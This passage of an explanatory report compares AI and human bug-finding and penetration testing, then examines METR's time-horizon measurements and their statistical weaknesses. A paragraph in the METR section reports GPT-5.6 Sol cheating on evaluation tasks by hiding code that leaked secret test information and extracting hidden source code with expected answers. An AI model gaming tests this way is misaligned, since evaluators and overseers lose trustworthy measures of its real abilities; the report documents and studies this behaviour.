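Tying with Fuzzilli is still a strong result for a language model, because Fuzzilli is a specialist tool and V8 is already thoroughly fuzzed. Big Sleep might beat an ordinary fuzzer on less carefully tested software. But the comparison covers only recent changes to one program, so it can't show which tool would find more bugs in old code.

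Groß could not say which tool was cheaper per bug. Google's engineers have done some work to make the fuzzing system efficient but have not done the same for Big Sleep, and they have tuned neither for the lowest cost per bug. A cost comparison would therefore partly measure how much tuning each tool received.

### Overlap and blind spots

Groß estimates that the tools' finds overlapped by 25% in the six months of reports, counting flaws that both tools actually reported. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the overlap was about 60%, which is an estimate of how many flaws both tools were able to find.

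Groß acknowledges that the method behind the 25% figure tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that developers may fix a flaw reported by either tool before the other can find it. The 60% figure could be too high if the model's training data described some of the older flaws.

The difference matters to anyone thinking of switching off the fuzzer. If the percentages are shares of all the flaws that either tool found, the totals of 45 and 37 would break down as follows:

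| Overlap | Found by both | Only by Big Sleep | Only by Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 | 29 | 21 |
| 60% | 31 | 14 | 6 |

Without Fuzzilli, Google would have missed nearly a third of the flaws if the overlap was 25%, and about an eighth if it was 60%. Groß recommends using both methods, which makes sense on either estimate.

Low overlap between the flaws found by AI and by fuzzers does not prove that they are good at different things, because AI models also overlap little with one another. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the company Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects using the same scaffold. Of the 121 potential issues left after Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three. When software contains many flaws and each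 search finds only a few, two searches will seldom find the same ones, so some of the difference between what Big Sleep and Fuzzilli found is probably due to luck.

A fuzzer usually notices a bug only when the program visibly fails, such as by crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work, rarely cause such failures. Suppose an online shop lets a customer order minus two shirts and pays the customer the price of two. A fuzzer could trigger this bug a thousand times without detecting a problem, while a model that reads the code might recognise that the order makes no sense. Anthropic tried four ways of using models to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best.

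Fuzzers also struggle with concurrency bugs, which depend on the exact timing of operations that run at the same time. In a 2023 talk about Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith gave these as an example of bugs that remained hard to find by fuzzing.

A heavily fuzzed function can still contain an ordinary bug. Testers often measure how many lines of code a fuzzer has run, but the same line can behave differently under other settings. Google (2024) gives the example of cJSON, a library for reading data files. A person had already written a small program that let a fuzzer test one of cJSON's functions. When an AI system wrote a new program for the same function, the fuzzer found a previously unknown vulnerability, so in this case AI improved the fuzzer instead of replacing it.

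The weaknesses of language models are less clear. An agent has to pick out suspicious code before testing it, so it may overlook a flaw that appears only when several harmless-looking features interact. A fuzzer can try huge numbers of combinations without any reason to suspect them. This may be why Fuzzilli still finds flaws that Big Sleep misses.

### Ten professionals and an AI agent on one network

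*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison with professionals. Ten penetration testers and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a large research university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. Five of the sections were accessible only through the university's private connection. The testers and agents all had accounts with a student's permissions.

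The testers were well qualified. Four had found critical flaws in software with at least 500,000 users, and one of the four ran a penetration-testing firm. The researchers selected the testers from volunteers, so the group was not a random sample of the profession. Each tester received $2,000 regardless of results and could work for up to ten hours over four days.

The main AI entrant was ARTEMIS, a scaffold that the researchers built for the study. A supervising model assigns jobs to helper agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Up to eight helpers worked at once. One version used only GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

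Each valid flaw earned between 1 point (informational) and 8 points (critical) for severity, plus points for technical difficulty. If the tester exploited the flaw, the difficulty score was the difficulty of finding it plus the difficulty of exploiting it. If the tester only confirmed that the flaw existed, the score was the difficulty of finding it minus a fifth of the difficulty of exploiting it. A critical flaw rated 3 for both kinds of difficulty earned 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points if exploited and 3 − 0.6 + 8 = 10.4 if only confirmed.

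These are seven of the 15 entrants in the ranking, with the human testers numbered as in the study:

| Place | Entrant | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tester 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Tester 2 | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 4 | Tester 4 | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
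| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, and its rank does not depend much on the scoring formula. It would have come second on severity alone, and third on either technical difficulty or the number of valid flaws. The order of the human testers depends more on the formula. Tester 4 came fourth mainly because the formula penalized flaws that a tester found but did not exploit. With full credit for those flaws, Tester 4 would have come first and ARTEMIS third.

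The scaffold made a large difference. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored slightly below the median human score of 59. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the same model beat only two people, and in CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold, it came last. Yet on Cybench, the collection of tasks from hacking contests, GPT-5 did about equally well in ARTEMIS and CyAgent. A test of self-contained tasks would not have shown ARTEMIS's advantage on a large network.

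ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals did. Of the professionals' 71 reports, one was wrong and one was a duplicate. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS made two false reports out of 11, and the GPT-5 version made four false reports and one duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page, a mistake that would have been obvious to anyone looking at the screen.

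Trouble with graphical interfaces also caused ARTEMIS to miss a critical flaw that gave eight of the ten human testers control of a Windows machine. But working through text commands helped it on an old server whose web page would not load in modern browsers. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into that server, while no human tester did.

When the researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, it found each at least once. This suggests it was better at exploiting a weakness than at noticing where one might be.

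The study's figures for rank and cost are easy to combine wrongly. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour but came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the roughly $60 that an average US penetration tester earns. These rates give the following costs per valid flaw over ten hours:

| Entrant | Valid flaws | Cost per valid flaw |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | $30 |
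| Tester 1 | 13 | $46 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | $66 |
| Average tester | 6.9 | $87 |

On this measure, the best professional was cheaper than the best AI system. However, the figures give minor and critical flaws equal weight. They also leave out the staff who watched the agents throughout, the time spent checking false reports, and an employer's costs beyond wages. At the $2,000 the researchers actually paid, the average tester's flaws cost $290 each.

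Ten people and one run of each ARTEMIS version are too few to establish a precise ranking. Real penetration tests usually last one to two weeks, and the extra time might favour people, because the top testers were more likely than ARTEMIS to use one flaw to get further into the network. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Tester 1 had the advantage of studying the network before the official start. ARTEMIS may have had an advantage too, since the researchers designed a second version of the scaffold after comparing ARTEMIS's approach with Tester 2's.

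Still, the study is good evidence that by late 2025 an AI agent could outperform a typical professional, though not the best professionals, in a short test. Models have since become much better at attacking simulated networks, so a repeat of the study with current models would probably favour AI more.

### Hacking contests between people and AI

Contests attract far more human competitors than a study can hire, but organisers have less control over how hard people try. In 2025, 403 teams registered for an online contest called "AI vs Humans", which had 20 challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that the best AI team finished in the top 5% of registered teams, and in the top 13% of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge. The fastest human teams included experienced contest players who already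 knew the standard techniques.

CAI, the best AI entrant, ran mostly without human help. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that it had solved 19 of the 20 challenges and stood sixth overall after three hours, when its developers paused it. It won $750 as the top AI team. Because it never solved the last challenge, it slipped from sixth to somewhere in the top 20, according to *CAI* (2025). In Cyber Apocalypse, which had 62 challenges, CAI solved only 20 and came 859th. Its success in the smaller contest was therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a broader set of problems.

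Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, made a more careful comparison in November 2025 at its NeuroGrid event, where human-only teams and teams using AI attempted the same 36 challenges. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate across the whole field, but at only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best AI teams were three to four times faster than the best human teams. However, the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI team solved 32.

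*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) examined a smaller contest with 95 human participants. It tested four fully autonomous agents, which directed their own instructions and use of tools, on the same new challenges. The agents came second overall and outperformed most of the human teams. The researchers also studied 41 of the participants as they used an AI assistant. Teams handed it larger parts of the work as the contest went on.

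The AI entrant at Codegate, a major South Korean contest, faced a much stronger field in July 2026. 김 (2026), in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, reports that 3,333 people from 88 countries entered the online qualifying round. Twenty teams reached the 24-hour open final, and 20 individuals under 19 reached the 12-hour junior final. The university KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum developed the AI system, which competed as a guest and could not win a prize. The system came 18th in the open division and second among the juniors.

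The AI system had ranked much higher early in the open final. According to *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (2026), it worked without human help and was seventh after about four hours. The early rankings were unreliable because many teams had solved challenges but were still checking their answers before submitting them. Each challenge also lost value as more teams solved it. The AI may have solved the easier challenges quickly, then fallen behind as those challenges lost value and people solved harder ones.

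Finishing ahead of even a few finalists at such a contest is a respectable result, but it does not show how AI compares with people working alone. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that the strategy of combining several AI models decided who won. The autonomous system was therefore competing against some of the world's best hackers, who also had AI tools. The result suggests that expert guidance still added a lot, at least to the AI available in that contest.

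Such mixed teams have become common. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had AI agents, compared with 33 of the top 100. Half of all solutions came within 13.8 hours of the start, down from 26 hours in 2024, and 15 teams solved every challenge, up from two. AI probably contributed, but the challenges and competitors had also changed. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the correct answers, although people may have used AI through their own accounts. Strong teams were the most likely to bring agents, so their high rankings do not show that the agents made them better.

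Some contests now require people to use AI. 안 (2026), in *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최*, describes a South Korean competition whose 160 finalists had to build agents that could solve security problems on their own. Results from a contest like this can't serve as a baseline for people working without AI, though they can show who works best with it.

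## METR's measurements of long software and research tasks

METR's time horizons cover ordinary programming and the engineering side of machine learning research, as well as hacking. The earliest models measured date from 2019, when the longest horizon was about two seconds. By autumn 2026 it was about a working week. METR had to keep adding longer tasks to follow that growth, and it has timed people on very few of the longest ones, so the recent horizons are less certain than the early ones.

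### The March 2025 study

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sets:

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Machine learning research engineering |

In one three-second task, the AI has to pick which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands for the computer to run). In a 56-minute task, it has to work out the rules for converting data files from one format to another, using examples, and write a program that does the conversion. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster without changing what the tool does. Kwa and colleagues wrote the tasks that take seconds so that they could measure models released before 2023, which could do little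 of the longer work.

The human times came from professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers used their own estimates instead of measured times.

Each agent tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. On HCAST tasks with graded scores, the agent had to reach the same target as the human participants. On the seven RE-Bench tasks, it had to match the average score that hired experts achieved in seven to nine hours.

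OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. A later version of the paper added OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. That is 3,300 times as long, or 11.7 doublings at an average of one every 6.3 months. The trend line through all the leading models gave a slightly slower rate of one doubling every 207 days (6.8 months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Because o3 was clearly above the line, Kwa and colleagues suggested that progress might have sped up since 2024.

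METR's researchers trusted the doubling time more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. If a test happens to include many that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth from one model to the next stays about the same.

Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed attempts to see what had improved. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed. The later OpenAI model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Cases of giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, but o1 was failing on harder tasks. Much of the growth in horizons thus seems to have come from recovering better after mistakes, which matters more the longer a task is.

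### The January 2026 revision

Most of the tasks METR used to determine the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). This became a problem as the best models' horizons approached that length. For Time Horizon 1.1, published in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, bringing the total to 228. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or a loophole that let a model pass without doing the work.

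The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used time estimates for the rest. Even so, the extra tasks made the results for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times.

METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models, including these:

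| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR has published three time horizons for o3, of 94, 110 and 121 minutes. Differences of this size are unsurprising given the wide confidence intervals, but they are a good reason not to rely much on the exact number of minutes.

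The revision lowered the estimates for the older models and raised those for the newer ones, which made recent growth look faster:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for pre-2023 models. For models since 2023, it fell from 165 to 131 days, which raises the growth rate from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. The two columns cover mostly the same models, so the choice of tasks probably accounts for most of that change. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

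The doubling time is shorter for later models on both sets of tasks. Comparing models within a column gives better evidence that progress itself sped up, because the tasks stay the same. However, the estimates since 2024 come from few models, and METR gives no confidence interval for them.

### Running out of hard tasks

The revised suite was nearly saturated within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours), more than twice that of Opus 4.5. Cotra warned against taking the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because the suite has few very long tasks and many of the times given for humans to complete them are rough guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026,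 but by March thought that prediction was much too low.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026. It estimated at least 16 hours for the model, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval extends below 16 hours, so "at least" describes METR's best estimate, not a guaranteed minimum. The same day, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

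A long time horizon is hard to estimate from only a few long tasks. Suppose a test has ten tasks that each take people about 20 hours, and a model solves five of them. Its 50% horizon appears to be 20 hours, but five successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%. If each doubling of task length roughly halves the odds of success, as in the earlier example of a four-hour agent, the true horizon could be anything from under 5 hours to over 80. Adding hundreds of tasks that take a few minutes would barely help, because the model would solve nearly all of them whether its horizon was 5 hours or 80.

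The interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon spans 2.7 doublings, or about a year of progress at one doubling every 131 days, which is too wide to date the model's abilities precisely. This uncertainty matters less for judging which of two models is better, because an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen both horizons.

Cheating made the newest models even harder to measure. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method to get a better result. It normally runs an agent six times on each task and uses language models and keywords to search the records for cheating. Several people then check whatever the search flags. When METR (2026) began testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed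 information about the secret tests used for scoring. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as successes would credit the model with work it had not done, while counting them all as failures could understate its ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR believes the instructions in the scaffold also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, which calls for some caution, though the account isn't flattering to OpenAI.

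### The November 2026 update

METR published a larger revision on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the abilities that publicly available models would need to speed up AI research and development. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the addition of some tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and others that are more open-ended.

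The human times for the new long tasks are estimates. Timing people on them would be very expensive. Nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks in the 2025 study failed. If half of all attempts at a 40-hour task failed, getting three successful times would take about six attempts, or up to 240 hours of work. Ten such tasks could take almost as many hours as all the human attempts in the 2025 study combined. Estimates avoid that cost but, as with AISI's hacking tasks, overestimating the times for only the longest tasks would make growth look faster than it was.

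GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this result to The Information, a technology news site, and gives a doubling time for task length of about 3.6 months. The increase from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 to Astra's 40 hours in September 2026 roughly supports that rate, since it amounts to 2.9 doublings in ten months, or one every 3.4 months. The two horizons come from different sets of tasks, so the close match may be partly luck.

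A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly tenfold growth in a year. This is much faster than the original seven months, but not clearly an acceleration since January. It equals about 110 days, between METR's January figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 2025 study found a doubling every seven months, but Faisal and Newsroom America both write that the original chart showed four, which is close to the January figure for models since 2023. Their version makes the trend look steadier than it was.

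A work-week horizon also doesn't mean that Astra can reliably finish a week's work. If the 40 hours is a 50% horizon, like METR's earlier headline figures, the 2025 study's ratio between 50% and 80% horizons implies that Astra would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people no more than about seven to ten hours.

Outside reanalyses have mostly supported METR's estimated growth rate more than its estimates of the time horizons. For example, ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

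### Tasks with and without clear feedback

The time horizon covers tasks that a computer can score. METR's November update also included research work that needs human judgment, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to the other.

The speed and clarity of feedback could matter in training. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of attempts automatically. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where the method is harder to apply, because success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

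Feedback also helps during the task itself. An agent that has to make a program 30 times faster can change something, measure the speed and try again, so it finds out within minutes if an idea is bad. A researcher who picks an unpromising question might not find out for a year, and even then might not know whether the question or the execution was at fault. An agent that is mediocre at judging ideas can still do well on tasks with quick feedback by testing a lot of them.

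METR had seen signs of this difference in 2025. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to find information they hadn't been given. To check this, they scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, resources were limited or conditions changed during the work. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But their performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. All the tasks were scored automatically, so even the messiest were tidier than much real work.

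In one of the November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. METR designs AI evaluations itself, so its researchers were well placed to spot a proposal that sounded plausible but would not measure anything useful.

The models were improving, however. METR described their designs as "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, and with Faisal's article, which states that no model cleared the bar. The explanation may be that a design could meet a minimum standard of competence without being one METR would choose to run. Either way, the best models were only close to the standard, which is a much weaker result than finishing a week of programming.

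In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No experiment can settle such an argument, so the test isolates judgment better than a programming task can. But if METR treated other people's scores as the correct answers, a model would lose marks for disagreeing with them even when it was right.

The philosophy test compares models with people directly. The result on evaluation design is harder to interpret without knowing how many human researchers' designs the same scorers would have found useful, since experts reject many of each other's proposals too. A complete failure by AI would show a large gap if the scorers would have accepted one human design in three, but it would be weak evidence of one if they would have accepted only one in fifty, unless the models had submitted a great many designs.

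These results also can't be used to calculate a doubling time, because the labels don't correspond to fixed amounts of ability. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows only the direction of progress. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work and said much more research was needed.

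### Why an eight-hour horizon does not automate a job

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee, even though eight hours is a normal working day.

First, METR's tasks need little prior context, while an experienced employee already knows the code, the customers and what colleagues tried last year. METR therefore thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. On METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half. AI agents succeeded on those jobs as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times would suggest.

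METR's second reason is the narrow range of tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In follow-up work on other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model might handle day-long tasks in one field and fail at tasks of a few minutes in another. A model's horizon on software tasks therefore gives little indication of what it can do in a field such as accountancy.

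The third reason is that METR's tasks have precise instructions and results that a computer can score, whereas most paid work involves dealing with other people and meeting standards that no program can check. Automatic scoring can also overstate a model's ability, since code might pass every test and still be so badly organised that a colleague would have to rewrite it before using it. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores.

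OpenAI reported a similar gap in the week of the November update. Its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the easily checked tasks in METR's original suite. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about what the gap means. Missing context and stricter standards could contribute, and employees may also give AI the jobs they find difficult.

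## How tasks, human timings and curve fitting affect time horizons

A time horizon depends on which tasks the testers chose, how long people took to do them, and what curve the testers fitted to the results. For the newest models, a reasonable change to any one of these can shift the horizon by a third or more. The doubling time changes less, because many of the errors affect old and new models alike.

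Nguyen and Fithian suggest five questions for anyone who wants to express AI ability in a human unit such as working time:

- Do the tasks resemble the real work that people care about?
- Can one number for a task's difficulty and one for a model's ability predict success well?
- Does the human time mean the same thing for every task, and did the testers measure it accurately?
- Does the human time predict whether a model succeeds?
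- Does the same increase in human time mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

Critics of METR have mostly pressed the first three. Nguyen and Fithian's own analysis deals with the last two.

### The people behind the timings

METR calls the professionals it times "baseliners". METR says those who attempt software tasks have more experience than those who attempt machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. Baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* advises. METR also describes their qualifications, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends for tests in chemistry and biology.

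The baseliners lack context because METR keeps its tasks self-contained, to be fair to both people and agents. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives the example of speeding up a program with a graphics chip. Someone who already knew the code might be faster than METR's figure, and someone who knew nothing about graphics chips would be slower. An "eight-hour task" therefore takes a particular kind of person eight hours. The 5-fold to 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code is bigger than any of the statistical corrections below.

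### Noisy times and the longest tasks

In a March 2026 modelling note, METR estimated that about 80% of the times from individual human attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length. Averaging several attempts reduces this error, but METR had no valid human timings for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. About 80% of those estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

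These errors do not simply cancel out, because the longest times on any noisy list are likely to be overestimates, which lengthens the horizons of the models that can solve those tasks. Suppose ten tasks would each really take a person ten hours, but the recorded times range from 4 to 25 hours. A model that solves all ten would appear to have completed a 25-hour task, when it had only completed ten-hour tasks.

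METR tried two ways of correcting for noise in the task lengths. First, it capped them at eight hours, which shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. Second, it added extra noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon without noise. This cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which was then the longest of any model, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR is very unsure of the size of this correction and cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

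According to the same method, noise in the human timings made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If that is right, the noise has also made recent growth look faster than it was.

### The attempts that failed

METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length. A failed attempt is hard to use, since someone who gives up after ten hours might have needed one more hour or might never have finished. But leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If one person finishes a task in four hours, another finishes in nine, and two others give up after ten hours each, METR's method gives a length of six hours, the geometric mean of four and nine. An employer would have paid for 33 hours and got two solutions, or 16.5 hours per solution.

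In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, which raised the models' horizons by between 28% and 47%. Correcting for noise lowers the horizons, so METR's published figures are not simply too high or too low.

ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of all the human times being too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another. This raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about five months of progress at METR's January estimate of one doubling every 131 days for models since 2023. Random uncertainty in the human times mattered much less, widening the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Doubling times barely changed in any of these tests.

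If the baseliners who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled than those who did the easier ones, the human times for the long tasks would be too short. The newest models' time horizons would then be too short as well, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data and has asked METR for the data.

### Replacing the 50% line with a human one

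People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so some analysts have compared models' success rates with people's instead of with a fixed 50%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits one curve to the baseliners' success rates and another to each model's, and defines the horizon as the task length at which the curves cross. Up to that length, the model is at least as reliable as the people METR hired. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

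That would be a much more direct test of whether AI has overtaken experts, but the result depends heavily on the baseliners. In the comments on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the author accepts that METR's baseliners were not especially well motivated. If motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point for Claude Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes.

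If the two curves were nearly parallel, a small change in either would move their crossing point a long way, which would explain this swing. The author argues that the estimated date of human-level performance is steadier, moving only from early to late 2026. But the crossing point can still fall from 800,000 years to 36 minutes after one plausible change in the human data, so it cannot show that a model has overtaken humans.

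### Mistakes and choices in the curve

METR corrected an error in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026, shortening recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Its software had penalised steep curves, a common precaution called regularisation, but the penalty was strong enough to make every curve too shallow. The strongest models' curves therefore fell to 50% success at longer task lengths, which made their horizons too long. The penalty also tended to shorten weak models' horizons, so growth looked slightly faster than it was.

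The shape of the curve causes a second problem. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail trivial ones. If the formula predicts 99.9% success on a group of easy tasks and the agent manages 90%, the best fit becomes much shallower, which changes the estimate for tasks hundreds of times longer.

As a test, METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. This improved the model's results, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The failures on easy tasks had therefore raised the reported 50% horizon.

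METR then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data, including simple rolling averages and curves that leave more room for occasional failures. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Other models were generally less affected, because their horizons were further from the suite's longest tasks. A version of METR's formula that gives every model the same slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. It puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours 20 minutes.

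The 80% horizon is even less reliable than the 50% horizon, because METR calculates both from the same two-parameter curve. METR (2026) acknowledges that a model's 80% horizon could fall when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails, because the improvement makes the whole curve shallower. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% figures are wrong by about a factor of ten, much more than METR's own alternatives suggest. For someone who needs a reliable agent, its measured success rate on short tasks is therefore a better guide than its 80% horizon.

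### Why a tenfold increase can mean different things

Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They used the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for AI. A task counts as difficult if models that do well on other tasks tend to fail it. The method, item response theory, is also used to analyse standardised school tests.

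In its simpler form, their model is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, α is the model's ability, t is the human time, and β is a slope that all the models share. The new part is f, a curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can be steep in some places and flat in others, but it can never go down. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's. A fuller version also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and groups of related tasks to be unusually hard or easy.

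The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes people 20 minutes is therefore hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes them 3 minutes. This makes moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

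The most affected models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Going from 4 minutes to 15 is almost two doublings, or about a year of progress at the original rate of one doubling every seven months, but it took only a small improvement in ability. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the flat stretch does not explain why recent horizons are so long.

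Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting. Both versions predicted success better than the standard curve on all 12 measures. The gain was concentrated in those middle-ranking models, and for most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance.

They also plotted the models' abilities without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, the points were almost identical to METR's published horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of the models' ability at its tasks, even where the labels in minutes are misleading. The exponential trend reflects the choice of unit as much as the models' progress, because their ability scores rose fairly steadily and show exponential growth when converted into human time.

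Nobody knows whether the conversion stays close to a straight line beyond 30 hours, where METR's earlier tasks ended. If it has another flat stretch between, say, 30 and 100 hours, a slightly better model's time horizon could appear to jump from one working week to several.

### When a few tasks drive the result

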